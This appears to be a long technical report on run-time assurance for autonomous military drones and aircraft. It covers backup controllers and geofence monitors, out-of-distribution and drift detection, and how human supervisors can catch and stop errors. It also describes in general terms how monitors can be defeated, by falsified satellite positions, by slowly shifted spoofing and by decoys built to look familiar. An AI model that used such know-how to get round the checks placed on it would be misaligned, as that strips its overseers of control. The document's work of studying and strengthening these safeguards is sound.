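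The threshold also has to change with speed. At 40 m/s the same formula gives 140 m, but it assumes that the turn still takes 3 s, and a faster drone needs longer. At a given angle of bank, the turning radius grows with the square of the speed, so a drone banked at 45 degrees needs about 41 m to turn parallel to the boundary at 20 m/s and about 163 m at 40 m/s. Switching 140 m before the boundary would therefore be too late at the higher speed. A designer who tested the 70 m threshold only at cruising speed might not discover the problem until the drone flew faster.

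### What the ASTM standard requires

The standards body ASTM International turned this arrangement into a standard for uncrewed aircraft, F3269. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) calls the approach run-time assurance and offers it as a way to get approval for functions, including machine learning, that engineers cannot certify by the usual methods. The standard separates the outer limit, which the aircraft must never cross, from an earlier trigger threshold. In the example, the outer limit lies 20 m inside the boundary and the threshold 90 m inside. The backup controller flies the aircraft between the two. If the aircraft still crosses the outer limit, the arrangement has failed, even if every part worked as designed.

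Designers must account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. They must also work out the system's coverage, which the standard defines as the conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some backup controller can deal with it, and make sure that the system operates only in those conditions. If a monitor works in winds up to 15 m/s but the backup turn works only up to 10 m/s, coverage ends at 10 m/s. A commander who launches in a stronger wind has no assurance that the backup turn will work.

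False satellite signals can defeat the whole system, because the monitor will calculate a safe margin even as the drone leaves its area. ASTM therefore requires a separate component that checks incoming data before the monitor uses it, for example by testing whether independently measured values are consistent. If a drone's satellite receiver shows it standing still while its airspeed sensor reads 20 m/s in light wind, a sensor is faulty or receiving false signals. An attacker who shifts the false position slowly would be harder to detect this way.

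ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for a well-designed complex controller. A poor controller will keep pushing the aircraft to its limits, and each takeover by the backup controller adds risk.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching to the backup controller is abrupt. A drone that is tracking a vehicle near the edge of its permitted area may lose the vehicle when the backup takes over, even though a small change of course would have kept the drone inside the area.

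A control barrier function is a function h of the system's state that the designer writes to be positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit of safety. A filter changes the controller's command only as much as it must to keep h from going negative. Many filters solve an optimisation problem at every step to find the safe command closest to the original.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used a cheaper method. Their software, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now, and takes the smallest margin along that predicted path. This is much like the robustness of an "always" rule, calculated for a flight that has not happened yet. The software then mixes the two commands:

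command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

With an invented β of 0.05 per metre, the backup controller contributes about 5% of the command when the predicted margin is 60 m, half at 14 m, and all of it at zero.

In September 2024 the researchers flew Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight-control software. Over five flights they completed 14 test points with limits on altitude, position and g-force, applied separately and together. A human pilot tried to break the limits. In one test the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to descend below 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed within both limits. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

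An uncooperative pilot makes this a more convincing test than a routine flight, but the measured g-force still overshot its limit by fractions of a g because the jet's real actuators behaved less simply than the modeled ones. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. The mathematical guarantee applies to the model, which treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. The test also used a human pilot rather than an autonomous controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related filter that supervised a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

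### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

Crewed fighters provide the best evidence that an automatic takeover can work in service. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts an aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The recovery begins when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, according to Edwards AFB, the California air base where much of the testing took place. The autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the jet is clear of the ground.

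Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes an automatic recovery after a student pilot fainted in a turn of more than 8 g and his jet dived from over three miles up. His instructor could see the jet clearly but had no way to control it. He repeatedly radioed "Two recover," but the student could not hear him. With less than four seconds left before impact, the jet rolled upright and climbed by itself.

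ASTM uses Auto GCAS as an example of run-time assurance in which the usual roles of person and machine are reversed. The simple autopilot is the trusted backup, and ASTM classes the pilot as the "unassured function" because a licensed pilot may still faint or become disoriented.

In testing, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. If those recoveries were independent and typical of service, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560, at 95% confidence. The system entered service in 2014. In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install it on its F-16s. The US Navy is also adopting it for two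 of its jets, according to a 2026 report in Aviation Week.

Counting saves requires judging what would have happened without the software. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credited the software with three saves on the F-22, while Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, counted one. In a disputed case from 2016, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the jet himself. The F-22 version is cruder, using a fixed minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a map of the terrain. Lockheed also lacked the data to analyse the F-22 events in its usual way.

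A count of saves is also of little use for judging the crash rate without flying hours. This omission had hurt the programme itself, which the Air Force halted in the 1990s. When Colonel Pete Mapes reviewed the evidence in 2003, the accident figures did not include flying hours. Once he added them, the figures clearly showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, rather than from combat or mechanical failure.

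Few limits on an autonomous weapon are as easy to enforce automatically as the one Auto GCAS handles. The terrain does not move, the map is loaded before take-off, and pulling up is nearly always better than hitting the ground.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A and elsewhere

Machine-learning software has also flown the X-62A. The Air Current reports that a protection system monitored over 200 limits during these flights. When the jet approached a limit, the system disconnected the experimental software, stabilised the aircraft and gave control to a human safety pilot. The protection system dates from the late 1990s, and the Air Force left it unchanged when it upgraded the jet in 2022 to run machine-learning software.

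This allowed the teams to experiment quickly. Edwards AFB reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. This work led to dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* adds that the safety pilots never had to disengage the software during the dogfights. The pilots' switch was only one of two protections, so this encouraging result is not evidence that the learned software stayed within all 200 limits by itself.

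More recent tests have extended the method. DefenseScoop reports that the X-62A has made 27 autonomous interceptions over eight flights using live infrared data. In July 2026, the Air Force and the research agency DARPA announced that they had flown a standard F-16 with an add-on autonomy kit. Its pilot can use a switch to change between human and AI control, according to D'Urso (2026) in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*. All these jets carry a person who can take over, but a small attack drone does not, so its backup controller has to work without that help.

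Research on uncrewed machines has concentrated on making the backup less restrictive. A Simplex monitor relies on an estimate of the states from which the backup controller can recover, and an overly cautious estimate causes needless takeovers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adjusts this region during operation to suit current conditions. Its developers tested the method on a controller trained by imitation, first in simulation and then in physical experiments. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea to perception and lets the learned and safety components exchange more information than in earlier designs.

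These monitors still depend on testing before deployment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that tests show how a system fails and help engineers set the monitor's thresholds.

### False activations

A monitor that intervenes too often can make a system less safe. Suppose a drone's monitor checks a limit ten times a second during a two-hour patrol, or 72,000 times in total. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the chance of at least one needless takeover per patrol is slightly above 50%. If 50 such drones each flew one patrol, there would be about 36 needless takeovers on average.

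The designer could require three alarms in a row before switching. This filters out most isolated errors but delays the switch by 0.2 s, during which a drone at 20 m/s covers another 4 m. It also does little against a fault that lasts several readings, such as a bad satellite fix. ASTM asks designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching back and forth between controllers. Designers can prevent this switching with two thresholds, so that the backup takes control 90 m from the boundary and returns it only at 120 m.

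People respond to false alarms by turning off the protection. RTCA's *January Plenaries* describes two accidents in which pilots had silenced their terrain warnings to avoid unwanted alerts and then flew into mountains. The first, in Alaska in 2015, killed nine people. Because of this risk, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements: first do no harm, second do not interfere, and third prevent collisions. That order is why the system waits until the last moment to pull up. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an evaluation of a NASA version for light aircraft, also measured "nuisance" alongside "protection".

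An enemy can also cause false activations on purpose. If a drone turns back whenever it seems to be near its boundary, an enemy who can falsify its position can easily send it home.

### When the backup action is dangerous

Simplex relies on the backup controller to bring the system to a safe state, but in war there may be no such state. If a drone is flying low to avoid radar, a backup that makes it climb exposes it. A drone that returns to its launch point may lead the enemy to its crew. A boat that stops its engines can drift into a shipping lane.

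Sometimes the safest backup is to crash the aircraft deliberately. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German design study for a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it cannot reach a populated one. This is reasonable for a cargo drone over empty fields, but much harder to justify for a drone that carries a live warhead and whose exact position is uncertain.

The obvious backup for a weapon is to hold fire. This usually prevents an attack drone's worst mistake, but an air defence system that doesn't fire can leave people unprotected, as happened with the Patriot battery at Dhahran. A monitor that disabled automatic fire on every doubtful reading could cause the same outcome. If there are several possible backups, ASTM suggests choosing the one with the lowest risk, but the vehicle may lack the information about its surroundings needed to rank them.

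A backup controller can also keep a vehicle within every limit it checks and still cause a problem it doesn't check for. Guardrails did not model or control the X-62A's airspeed, and the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) raises the related problem that most filters check a vehicle's immediate safety but not whether it can still complete its mission. For example, a drone that repeatedly turns back at its boundary may stay inside it but use up the battery power it needs to get home.

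### Rules with no sensor reading

Position, speed and time suit automatic checks because a sensor can measure them and a second sensor can test the first. No sensor can directly measure whether a target is lawful. A truck carrying shells can look identical from above to one carrying flour. A soldier who surrenders becomes protected under the law of war, although his uniform and his temperature on an infrared camera stay the same. Whether an attack is lawful also depends on the expected harm to civilians and the military advantage, neither of which a camera can record.

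Under ASTM's definition of coverage, the weapon lacks a monitor that can reliably detect when it should take its possible backup action, which is to hold fire. A second recognition model could check the first, but this would compare two estimates, and both models may make the same errors. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which concerns changes that AI agents propose to cloud-computing systems, similarly distinguishes runtime shields, which usually enforce formal limits on a system's state, from checks on the meaning of an action, which remain probabilistic.

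Designers can still surround the judgement with limits that a machine can check.

| Rule | What the monitor compares | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the marked area | Position with a stored boundary | An enemy falsifies the position |
| Attack only before 14:30 | Clock with the deadline | Civilians arrive at 14:10 |
| No attack within 500 m of a listed hospital | Target's position with the list | A new hospital is missing from the list |
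| Attack only lawful targets | No direct reading; at best a model's score | The score is high and the target is a school bus |

The first three limits are valuable because they reduce the number of places and times in which a mistake can happen, but a drone could stay well within all three and still attack the bus. A monitor could also block a weapon's release unless an operator has recently given a digitally signed approval, since software can check a signature and a time. This check would show that somebody had approved the attack, but not that the person had seen enough to approve it.

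## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and declining performance

An onboard monitor can check a drone's position against a map, but it has no correct answer to check a label such as "truck" against. It therefore has to look for indirect signs that the recognition model may be failing, such as an image unlike the training images, conflicting readings from two sensors, or a gradual change in the model's outputs. Engineers call inputs from outside the range of scenes in the training data "out-of-distribution".

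### Why a model can be confident and wrong

Recognition models usually assign labels from a fixed list. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes that a traditional classifier has to put every input into one of its training classes.

Suppose a model can classify objects only as trucks, tanks or buses. For each image it calculates a raw score per class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. A clear picture of a truck might get scores of 6, 2 and 1, which makes "truck" 97.6%. Then the camera passes over a combine harvester, which matches none of the three well, and the scores are 1, −3 and −4. "Truck" gets 97.6% again, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, and those are the same. The percentage measures how much better "truck" fits than "tank" or "bus", so it can be high even when all three fit badly.

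In *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain that object detectors working on overhead images often either label an unknown object as something similar or treat it as background. When a detector treats the object as background, it produces no label or confidence for a monitor to examine.

Detection models also make errors on familiar objects when conditions change. In *Multiple Distribution Shift* (2025), a study funded by the US Army and DARPA, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues tested this on simulated drone images of a city. Their clear-weather model had a precision of 0.75 in clear weather, meaning three quarters of its detections were right. On the hardest of three test sets, which mixed several kinds of bad weather, precision fell to 0.16. Recall, the share of objects the model found, fell from 0.62 to 0.14. Infrared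 detectors can also perform worse on degraded images. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), one infrared detector's score dropped from 77.6 on clean images to 28.1 with added noise and 7.9 with artificial snow.

Overall accuracy can hide a model's failure to recognise entire classes of object. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained models on satellite radar images of ships and tested them on much sharper images from another satellite. One model scored 64.5% across three types of ship, but it recognised 99.8% of the cargo ships, 0.3% of the fishing boats and none of the tankers. Cargo ships made up 64.5% of the test images, so a program that always answered "cargo" would have had the same overall accuracy.

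### Measuring a monitor, and the base-rate problem

A monitor's detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. The share of alarms that are real depends on both rates and on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among 100,000 images, 100 are unfamiliar and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or 8.7%, are real. If a drone analyses one image a second, its supervisor gets an alarm about every 90 seconds.

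A better detection rate would hardly help, because even at 100%, only 9.1% of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real at the original detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, less than a tenth of what it was.

If the drone moves to a region where 1 image in 10 is unfamiliar, 91% of the same monitor's alarms are real. The monitor also flags 10.4% of all images, up from 1.1%. This nearly tenfold rise is strong evidence that conditions have changed, so engineers can learn from the alarm rate across many vehicles even when most individual alarms are false.

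Monitoring teams should count encounters rather than video frames, because an odd-looking barn that stays in view for 20 seconds can set off hundreds of alarms.

Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from how often it is right. Engineers group predictions by confidence, compare each group's confidence with its share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model makes 600 detections at 90% confidence, of which 540 are right, and 400 at 80% confidence, of which 240 are right. The first group has no gap. The second is right 60% of the time, a gap of 20 points, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, or 0.08.

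A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every image has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) reports a milder case in a drone-detection system with a calibration error of only 0.057. In pairs of frames where the system located the drone correctly in one and wrongly in the other, the wrong one had the higher uncertainty only 62.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

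Most research on unfamiliar inputs reports AUROC, which summarises how well a score separates two groups across all possible alarm thresholds. A commander needs the detection and false-alarm rates at one particular threshold, and AUROC does not provide them.

### Distance from the training data

Just before a recognition model chooses a label, it has reduced the image to a long list of numbers, called a feature vector. Similar images tend to have similar vectors. A distance monitor stores the average vector μ of the training images in each class. For a new image with vector z, it calculates the distance to the nearest average:

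s = min over all classes c of ‖z − μ_c‖

The monitor flags the image if s is above a threshold. The harvester could be far from the averages for trucks, tanks and buses, even though softmax gave it 97.6%.

Awais and colleagues tested this by leaving one type of ship out of the training data and checking whether different scores could pick it out. For tankers in the sharper images, distance reached an AUROC of 87.9%. Softmax confidence reached only 42.5%, which is worse than guessing, because the models tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar tankers than about the ships they had trained on. In the coarser images, however, distance reached 48.0% and softmax 58.4%. All these figures are optimistic, because each is the best result among six models, and a navy would have to choose its model without knowing which unfamiliar ship would turn up.

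An input may also be unfamiliar only because it comes from a new example of a known type. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation for Open-Set Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition on Recording-Ordered Streams* (2026) describes tests of a system that identifies types of ship by their underwater sound and rejects those it does not recognize. The system wrongly rejected known types 30.0% of the time if the individual vessel was in the training data, and 45.1% if it was not. The AUROC for separating known types from new ones fell from 71.0 to 54.3. In war, most individual enemy vehicles will never have been recorded before, so a test that reuses the same few vehicles will overstate the monitor's performance.

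A check that needs less computation compares simple properties of an image, such as brightness and the number of edges, with their usual range in training. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined this check with two other monitors for a model that finds runways during landing. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approved approach, much like the rule-based monitors described earlier. The other detected unusual values inside the model. The model failed on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic images. Together the monitors caught about half of these failures, but also rejected 39% of the images the model had handled correctly.

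Dario and colleagues then degraded the images. With light noise, the check on simple properties rejected nearly every image, although the model was still correct on 68% of them. With heavy noise, the model failed on 82% of images, and the monitor inside it detected fewer than 6% of those failures, probably because the noise had also distorted the values the monitor relied on. These results are discouraging for such an easy task. A runway is large and flat, with standard markings and a fixed, mapped location, whereas a military vehicle may have none of these advantages.

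### Disagreement among models and sensors

Models with different training often give similar answers for familiar images and different answers for unfamiliar ones, so a monitor can use differing answers as a warning. A substitute that takes less computing is to run one model several times with random parts switched off and measure how much its answers vary. In the ship tests, this method scored between 49% and 52%, close to guessing. Awais and colleagues switched off parts only in the small final stage of each model, so a more thorough version might do better.

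In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) used conflicts among several models to decide which predictions to keep. Their software accepts as many predictions as it can while limiting contradictions, such as two different labels for one object. On an extended version of the simulated city images, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 13.6% higher than the best single model's across 15 test sets.

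Contradictions within one model's output can also reveal errors. Ngu and colleagues applied error rules learned from the training data, for example that pedestrians and vehicles should not overlap. Discarding suspect detections raised the clear-weather model's precision on the hardest test from 0.16 to 0.54 while barely reducing recall. But recall was only 0.13 afterwards, so the model still missed 87% of the objects. Better training data did more to improve recall, as models trained in one kind of bad weather found about a quarter of the objects without any such rules.

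Models that learn from similar data may share the same mistakes, so a different kind of sensor is more valuable than another model. Suttorp and colleagues designed their drone detector to lower its confidence when its visible-light and infrared cameras contradict each other. On 91 pairs of test videos, the two cameras together had an accuracy of 0.670, compared with 0.604 for infrared alone and 0.598 for visible light alone. However, the adjustment for contradictions made no measurable difference because the cameras almost never contradicted each other. A drone was in view in about 94% of the visible-light frames and 99% of the infrared ones. The software also treats a camera that detects nothing as having no information, so that camera can't contradict one that detects a drone. An air-defence unit watches mostly empty sky and needs to resolve cases where only one camera detects something.

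In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) compared the type of boat a camera identifies with the movement radar would measure, since an uncrewed attack boat may look like a pleasure boat without moving like one. The checks caught most simulated direct approaches, with false alarms on 4.9% of ordinary encounters. The false alarm rate rose to 12.3% for recreational boats, the most plausible disguise for a fast attacker, so a port with many pleasure boats would have more false alarms than the average suggests. Nobody has published recordings of real attacks for such a test, so Reifschneider joined simulated attacks to recorded tracks of civilian vessels and used their broadcast positions in place of radar.

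Even with one camera, a system can check its position estimates if it knows the geometry of the object in view. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a consistency test from satellite navigation to reject faulty estimates of an aircraft's position relative to a runway. The test would be much harder to apply to a vehicle of unknown size under a camouflage net.

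### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels, and comes with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one.

1. Engineers set aside n labelled images that the model did not train on. For each, they calculate an error score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
2. They choose an acceptable miss rate α and sort the scores. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, they take the 90th smallest score as the threshold q. The general rule is to take score number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
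3. For a new image, the set includes every label whose error score would be at most q. If q is 0.75, this means every label with a probability of at least 25%.

The guarantee is:

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds for any model, though a poor model will produce large, unhelpful prediction sets. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, apply the same idea to location, drawing a larger box around the model's estimate to allow for its error at a risk level the user chooses.

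But the guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If engineers calibrate in summer and the drone flies in winter, the images are not exchangeable. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that such violations are common and can produce misleading prediction sets.

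The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction can fail even when every object looks the same as before. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right label for 98% of trucks and 50% of ambulances. If five in six vehicles are trucks, average coverage is 90%. If trucks and ambulances become equally common, it falls to 74%. The mix of vehicles on a road can change overnight when an offensive begins. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports failures in experiments on medical images both when the images came from a different setting and when the mix of labels changed.

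The problem is worse when an object's true label is missing from the model's list, because no set can contain it. With the threshold above, the model gives the harvester the set {truck}, which looks as certain as a correct answer.

Researchers have proposed repairs, but each has requirements that may be hard to meet in war. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes two that give some calibration images more weight. One favours images that resemble the new conditions, and works if the weights are correct and the relation between images and labels has not changed. The other favours recent images, and its guarantee weakens as the drift grows. When nobody knows how conditions have changed, engineers can audit the model with labelled examples from the new setting, according to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution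 Shift* (2026). A unit that has just arrived in a new area has few such examples.

### The cumulative-sum test for slow drift

A slow decline may never produce one alarming day. The cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until they become significant:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is a measurement for day t, and k is an allowance slightly above its normal value. An alarm goes off when S reaches a limit h. Taking the maximum with zero stops a run of good days from driving S negative and hiding a later decline.

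Suppose a model leaves 2% of the vehicles it detects unlabeled on a normal day, and engineers set k = 3.5 and h = 6 percentage points. The model's surroundings change on day 4.

| Day | Unlabelled vehicles, x | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 6.0 (alarm) |

A simple alarm set at 7% would not have gone off. The detection delay, the time from the change to the alarm, is four days of data here. The average delay is roughly h ÷ (new level − k), so a rise to 5% takes about 4 days to detect and a rise to 4% about 12. A rise to 3% stays below the allowance, k, and may go undetected for a very long time. Lowering k or h shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

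The share of unlabelled vehicles is useful because engineers can calculate it without knowing what the vehicles were. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) reports a civilian example in which the share of minivans left unlabelled rose from 2.4% to 25.0% when developers applied a model to new roadside images. With the settings above, a jump of that size would trigger the alarm on the first day. The model still performed well on three of the four best-represented vehicle types, so engineers should test each type separately, because good results for cars could hide a decline for minivans. However, the new set had only 311 vehicles, and no driver was trying to avoid recognition.

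Measurements made without true labels can also raise false alarms or miss real declines in performance. The first snowfall may change the images a lot but barely affect the error rate. A new kind of decoy may raise the error rate without changing confidence, distance or the share of unlabelled vehicles.

### Deception, and the wait for the right answer

Most of the experiments test bad weather, a new camera or a new location, which can resemble parts of combat. Real military images are scarcer. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) uses a new collection from STORE, a European defence project, and notes that models trained on civilian images may do poorly on military targets. A force would also need images of vehicles that are damaged, hidden or covered in improvised armour, and would have to keep collecting them as the enemy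 adapts.

A good decoy defeats most of these methods because it is designed to look familiar. Its features are close to those of real targets, separate models agree on the label, and the conformal set contains only that label. As with false satellite signals, the best chance of detecting it comes from an independent source, in this case a sensor that measures something the decoy doesn't reproduce, such as heat or movement.

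Camouflage may cause a detector to report nothing. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that AUROC does not account for unknown objects that a detector misses, and uses measures that do. A monitor could therefore have an excellent AUROC even if the detector missed most of the unknown objects in the test.

Operators need true labels to confirm whether a model is getting worse, and in war these labels arrive late or never. An attack drone destroys its own camera when it strikes, and the wreck of the target may lie in enemy territory for months. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that software advising commanders may drift in ways its operators cannot detect. The right answer can be even harder to establish for this software than for a drone strike. If confirmed labels take 21 days to arrive and a cumulative-sum test needs four days' worth of labels to raise an alarm, a unit that makes 40 attacks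 a day will have made 1,000 with a declining model before the alarm.

The labels that do arrive are also a biased sample. They come mostly from attacked objects, so they can show that the model mistook a bus for a truck, but not that it missed a launcher. Analysts can partly correct for this by labelling a random sample of each day's images, including those in which the model found nothing. The same decoys may fool them, but they will notice many of the vehicles the model missed in fog. If they label 200 images a day and the model normally makes errors in 10% of them, they will find about 20 images with errors on a typical day, give or take four. A rise to 12% adds only four more, too few to stand out on any one day, so they would still need the cumulative-sum test to detect it.

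## What a human supervisor can notice and stop

A person has to judge many of the alerts from onboard monitors and drift tests. Armed forces often say that this person controls the weapon, which is true only if she can notice a problem, understand it and get an order to the weapon before it strikes. Designers can measure how long each of those steps takes.

### A time budget for one attack

Take a drone that selects a target by itself and hits it 30 seconds later unless its supervisor intervenes. The alert takes 2 s to reach her screen. She needs 12 s to work out what she is looking at and decide, and her order takes 2 s to travel back. That leaves:

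30 − (2 + 12 + 2) = 14 s

The drone also needs time to abort. If it takes 10 s to turn away and reach a place where it can safely come down, she has 16 s to act from the moment the alert appears. She uses 12 s on average, which leaves a margin of 4 s. Doubling the link delay in both directions would use up the whole margin.

Even if a supervisor decides in time on average, some of her stop orders will arrive too late. If her decision times follow a bell curve with a mean of 12 s and a standard deviation of 4 s, about 16% of them will exceed the 16 s she has. For 95% of stop orders to arrive in time, a designer has to give her another 2.6 s, perhaps by having the drone wait longer before it attacks.

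Now suppose a second drone raises an alert at the same moment. The supervisor spends 12 s on the first alert and another 12 s on the second, so she decides on the second 24 s after it appeared, 8 s too late. An operator-supervised drone attacks if she hasn't responded in time, possibly killing the wrong people, whereas a semi-autonomous one waits for her approval and only misses an opportunity to attack. Air defence is harder, because a battery that waits for approval may let a missile through.

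### How many vehicles one person can handle

Researchers who study human-robot teams use a simple formula for the number of vehicles one operator can handle, known as fan-out:

N = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs each time she attends to it. If each drone can work alone for 60 s and each interaction takes 15 s, she can attend to four others before the first needs her again, so she can supervise five drones in total.

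The formula assumes that every visit takes the same time, that drones need attention one at a time, and that the operator never rests. It also assumes that she loses no time switching between drones. If she needs 5 s to remember what each drone was doing, a visit takes 20 s and the answer falls to four.

A more serious problem for weapons is that the formula estimates how many vehicles an operator can keep working, not how many attacks she can stop. A drone with a neglect time of 60 s could select a target and hit it while she was looking at the other four. She therefore depends on alerts, and with the time budget above, she will be too late for any alert that appears less than 8 s after another. If each of five drones selects targets at random times, about once every ten minutes, the chance that a given alert is followed by another within 8 s is about 5%. With 20 drones it is about 22%.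 Real alerts will probably come this close together more often, because drones flying over the same convoy tend to find targets at the same time.

### Measuring the supervisor

Five measures describe how well a person supervises a system, and each has a weakness.

| Measure | What it records | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Seconds from an alert appearing to the operator giving an effective order | People in a test expect an alert, so they react faster |
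| Missed-alert rate | Share of alerts needing action that got none in time | Leaves out dangers that raised no alert |
| Override rate | Share of the machine's choices that the operator rejects or stops | A low rate has two opposite explanations |
| Workload | How much of the operator's capacity the task uses, from ratings or body sensors | Stress and tiredness affect the same signals |
| Trust calibration | How closely the operator's reliance matches the machine's reliability | Requires knowing when the machine was right |

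The override rate is the easiest metric to collect, since the event log already contains it, and also the easiest to misread. Suppose two units each review 1,000 recommendations and reject 20, an override rate of 2%. In the first unit, the machine made 20 errors, and the operators caught 19 and rejected one good recommendation. In the second, the machine made 100 errors, and the operators caught 10 and rejected 10 good recommendations. The first unit let one error through, and the second let through 90. A composite score of control that includes override rates has the same problem.

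To tell the two units apart, a force needs some cases with known answers. It can plant recorded scenes among the real ones, with the weapon disconnected, and count how many of the machine's errors the operators catch. If they catch 180 of 200, the true catch rate is probably within about four points of 90%. Approval times in the log are a cruder clue. If reading the evidence takes at least 8 s and half of all approvals take 2 s, many operators are not reading it.

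### Workload in a real swarm

DARPA's OFFSET programme tried to let one person direct a large swarm in a city. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* In November 2021 two commanders took turns directing ground robots and small drones through a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. On the main test days they had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and gave orders to groups, such as to survey a building. Software usually chose the vehicles and always planned their routes.

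Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates (about 3%) were above the overload threshold. The rate was higher on the day distinguished visitors came to watch, at 16% while they were there and 5% after they left. The longest overload came during a communications failure and lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, long enough for eight of the 30-second attacks in the time budget to take place one after another.

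The 3% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Both commanders had helped to develop the system. The researchers did not measure visual workload because no eye tracker would fit with the headset. Instead, they used an average from a model of a different task, although looking at the swarm was probably a large part of the job. The noise meter kept failing, and they replaced its bad readings with random values from the usual range.

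OFFSET's commanders also had a different job from someone supervising weapons. Their targets were printed markers, no vehicle carried a live weapon, and other team members kept watch for safety. Adams and colleagues measured whether the commanders could cope, not whether they would have noticed one drone about to attack the wrong building. Looking at each of 100 vehicles for 15 seconds takes 25 minutes. On one shift, some drones began falling just after launch in high wind, while the commander's display was receiving no telemetry. The commander could not order the drones home until the telemetry returned.

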